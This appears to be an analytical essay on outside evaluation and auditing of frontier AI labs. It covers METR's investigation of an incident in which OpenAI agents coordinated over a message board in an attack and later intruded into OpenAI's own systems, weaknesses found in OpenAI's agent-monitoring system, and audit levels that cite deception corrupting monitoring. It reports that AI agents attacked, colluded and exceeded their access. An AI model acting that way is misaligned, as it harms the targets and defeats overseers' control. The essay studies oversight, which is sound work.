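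The investigators' understanding improved as OpenAI gave them more transcripts, which they could not have obtained through general skill. On the first two visits they had only about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of a break-in. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 for the third visit, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. They had also thought a recurring word in the messages was the name of a project phase, until they learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

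OpenAI's terms imposed some of the limits. The company set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into its own systems, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The public depends on OpenAI's report for what happened before and after those dates. Fortune (2026) describes that report as covering the whole story. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed METR to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning publicly, while the private report had more than 100. METR stated that, apart from the removals it disclosed, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions.

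The terms also kept the investigators from finding out why the models were disposed to act this way. One OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. That might explain much of this behavior, but it was outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI also redacted some background on how it had trained the prototype, citing intellectual property. In July, METR had called for investigations into how an agent's "motives" arose from its training, but its own August investigation couldn't examine this.

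The amount of text also limited the investigators. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. At two million tokens each, or roughly 1.5 million words, one transcript would take a person 100 hours to read, and all 1,300 would take 65 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR found no case of these agents lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

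A second exercise at OpenAI overlapped with this one. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the devices they used stayed in the building. The researchers found several weaknesses that OpenAI hadn't known about. OpenAI said it had since fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact material from the summary, and the researchers weren't free to say if it had.

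### Skill that came in with the visitors

These results don't cleanly separate facts from skill, because many evaluators learned their skills at the companies they now evaluate. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, came from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist of the British institute, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Miles Brundage had worked on policy at OpenAI. If such people judge a model well, we can't tell how much of their insight came from the files and how much from what they already knew.

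A cleaner test would give the same files to two teams, one with former laboratory staff and one without, and compare their findings. None of these cases did that. METR's three visits come closest, because the team's skill changed little between July and August while its data grew a great deal, and its account improved. By then, at least for that team, lack of information was a bigger limit than lack of skill.

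Conversation with staff makes it even harder to separate withheld information from unwritten skill. The nine researchers explained how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and some of what they said was probably unwritten know-how. The physicists who visited Glasgow and Moscow to learn about sapphire also learned facts and practical skills together.

The confound limits what a government can conclude. A team of newly hired civil servants with the same files might have done much worse, especially at elicitation, since the results of adversarial testing depend heavily on the tester's skill. But Eric Schmidt's claim was about people outside the industry, which includes a researcher who has left OpenAI and can take her skill to a nonprofit or a regulator.

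### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want to turn these occasional visits into a profession. In frontier AI auditing, as they define it, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously checks whether developers' safety and security claims are true and whether their practices meet the relevant standards.

One argument for giving auditors inside access is that publishing more information wouldn't be enough. Many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential because they would help thieves, attackers or competitors, and most readers couldn't interpret them without expert help. An auditor can read them in private and publish a conclusion, as accountants do with a company's books. The auditor gets the information and brings the skill to interpret it, but everyone else has to trust the auditor.

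The paper therefore grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The costs are the paper's own loose estimates.

| Level | What the auditor can see | Time and cost | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system through its programming interface, with filters on or off; its chain of thought; an organisation chart and written statements | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
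| 2, moderate | Part of the inner workings of the key systems; samples of training logs and data; compute records; past incidents; interviews across departments | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
| 3, high | The full inner workings of every model; all training data; internal safety messages; authority to examine anything | Years; several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
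| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs and checks on the chips, plus unannounced inspections, by several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tricks that the designers of the checks have never heard of |

Auditors could already work at level 1 when the paper came out in January 2026, and the paper expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. It calls level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible with present technology. It suggests that with prompt investment, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, though it marks both dates as uncertain. Level 4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes that the other may cheat. Some of the technology needed for level 4 isn't ready, such as reliable ways to prove from the hardware what a chip has computed.

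The levels also guard against what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about the part she examined. She might find a flagship product well controlled while staff use a riskier model internally, or approve a model that the company then connects to new tools. At level 1 she can rule out few such errors. At level 2 she also checks that the deployed model is the one she tested.

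The paper recommends level 1 for frontier systems generally and level 2 for the most advanced developers, so its recommendations would mostly not apply to small companies, for which fixed costs are the heaviest burden.

Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would do the auditing, so their forecasts of when each level will be ready may be optimistic. The cost estimates are based on very few actual audits. Some of their proposals do go against their own interests, such as an official body to audit the auditors and limits on how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client.

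### The pledges of September 2026

Outside testers have usually seen a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could never have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on how a company monitors and controls a model, which a tester can't see from the model alone. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and is taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The facts still support its argument well, since the prototype that led the attack would never have reached a pre-release test.

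On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he wanted them to assess whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine during training whether a model is aligned. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

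Anthropic published the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. The METR employees have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models' networks.

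Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined kinds of redaction, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covered. These terms improve on the summer's pilot at OpenAI. METR's access excludes architecture, which matters less for judging safeguards than for researching why a model behaves as it does. The exclusion also keeps the arrangement below level 3 on the January scale, where an auditor has authority to examine anything.

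Only METR has this degree of access, but Anthropic has two lower tiers. Evaluators in the first, including SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, a British AI company owned by Accenture, and was talking to others, including Hugging Face.

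The parties had to bargain over these terms. Reuters had reported that same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaking trade secrets. One person familiar with such dealings told Reuters that the main problem was that the same fact can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. The redacted background on OpenAI's prototype is a fair example.

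On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. It presented the agreements as carrying out its promises under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He hoped the pilot would lead to a fuller arrangement.

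Both companies choose their own evaluators. METR's standard policy is not to take payment from developers for independent assessments of this kind, but it accepts free use of their models. It used about $400,000 worth for the Hugging Face investigation, as much as a level 1 audit might cost. A less friendly evaluator would have had to find that money elsewhere or read far less.

### Two gaps at once in the Boeing 737 MAX

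Aviation regulators have long faced the same problem, and with the Boeing 737 MAX they lacked both facts and expertise. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

Boeing didn't give an important test result to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the aircraft. According to the US House transportation committee's final report of September 2020, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

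Boeing also made the software much more powerful during development, so that each activation could move the horizontal tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing hadn't given the FAA any certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but its key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not.

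Any aeronautical engineer could have understood those facts from a one-page memo. But the FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, whom it authorised under a long-established scheme to assess the company's designs on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate.

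The FAA had few of its own engineers on the system, so it had nobody well placed to ask why the figure of 0.6 was still in the paperwork. Without the new figure, it had no reason to assign more. A legal right to more documents wouldn't have helped much, since the FAA already had ample power to demand them.

The Boeing case suggests that access alone is not enough. The authorised employees had full access but worked for Boeing, and the House committee found that several of them knew about the simulator result and didn't report it to the FAA. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson, blaming excessive self-certification and deference under commercial pressure. METR's six staff at Anthropic have less access than a Boeing engineer had, but Anthropic doesn't employ them.

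The comparison with the FAA understates an AI regulator's difficulty in one way. The FAA had written standards, decades of accident reports, and staff who could have caught the problem had they looked. A new AI agency would have little of that to rely on if its delegates failed.

### Too few examiners, and too close

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison weakens the company's case, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. He argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", since they would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Other security specialists in the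 same article were more positive, though none of them had seen the arrangement at work. The volume of material supports Krell's view, since six people reading full-time would need about 11 years to get through the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident alone.

Governments have a harder time than METR. Brundage and colleagues write that most governments struggle to build and keep enough expertise, and that they adapt slowly while models change fast. The paper proposes that private organisations do most of the auditing while governments set the minimum standards, license the auditors and punish negligence. An August article in Fortune (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, accepts that most expertise in frontier AI safety sits inside the developers, but denies that technical talent is lacking, since organisations such as METR already exist. Both may be right, because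 there is enough talent for a handful of reviews a year but probably not enough to station a team in every developer.

Companies are reluctant to admit more people because they fear leaks, including evaluators taking what they learn to a rival. Evaluators can also expose information by accident. METR (2026) disclosed that in March a programming error by one of its researchers left a web application open to the internet for several days, and an attacker stole a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher had no access to sensitive data. METR also found that some sensitive model outputs had been reachable in principle, although it believes the attacker didn't reach them. Having evaluators use company laptops and offices reduces this risk, and it also lets the company watch them work.

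A shortage of evaluators also weakens their independence. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts hold shares in the developers, and that excluding all of them might leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar the person who leads an audit from directly holding shares in the company under audit, and let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. Waiting periods between jobs would do more to reduce the influence of loyalty to a former employer than that of hoping to be hired by a future one.

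In a footnote to the Hugging Face investigation, METR was unusually frank that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It said these considerations affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. Readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been more critical. The investigators also warmly praised OpenAI for its openness. The praise may have been deserved, but an organisation hoping to return would have reason to offer it anyway.

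An evaluator that a company can stop inviting always risks losing access if it writes a critical report, however skilled its staff. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators. If such a law gave them a right of entry that the company couldn't withdraw, they would no longer face that risk. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even then, embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources or their findings carry little weight when the company decides what to build. The terms Anthropic announced in October don't oblige it to change anything if METR objects.
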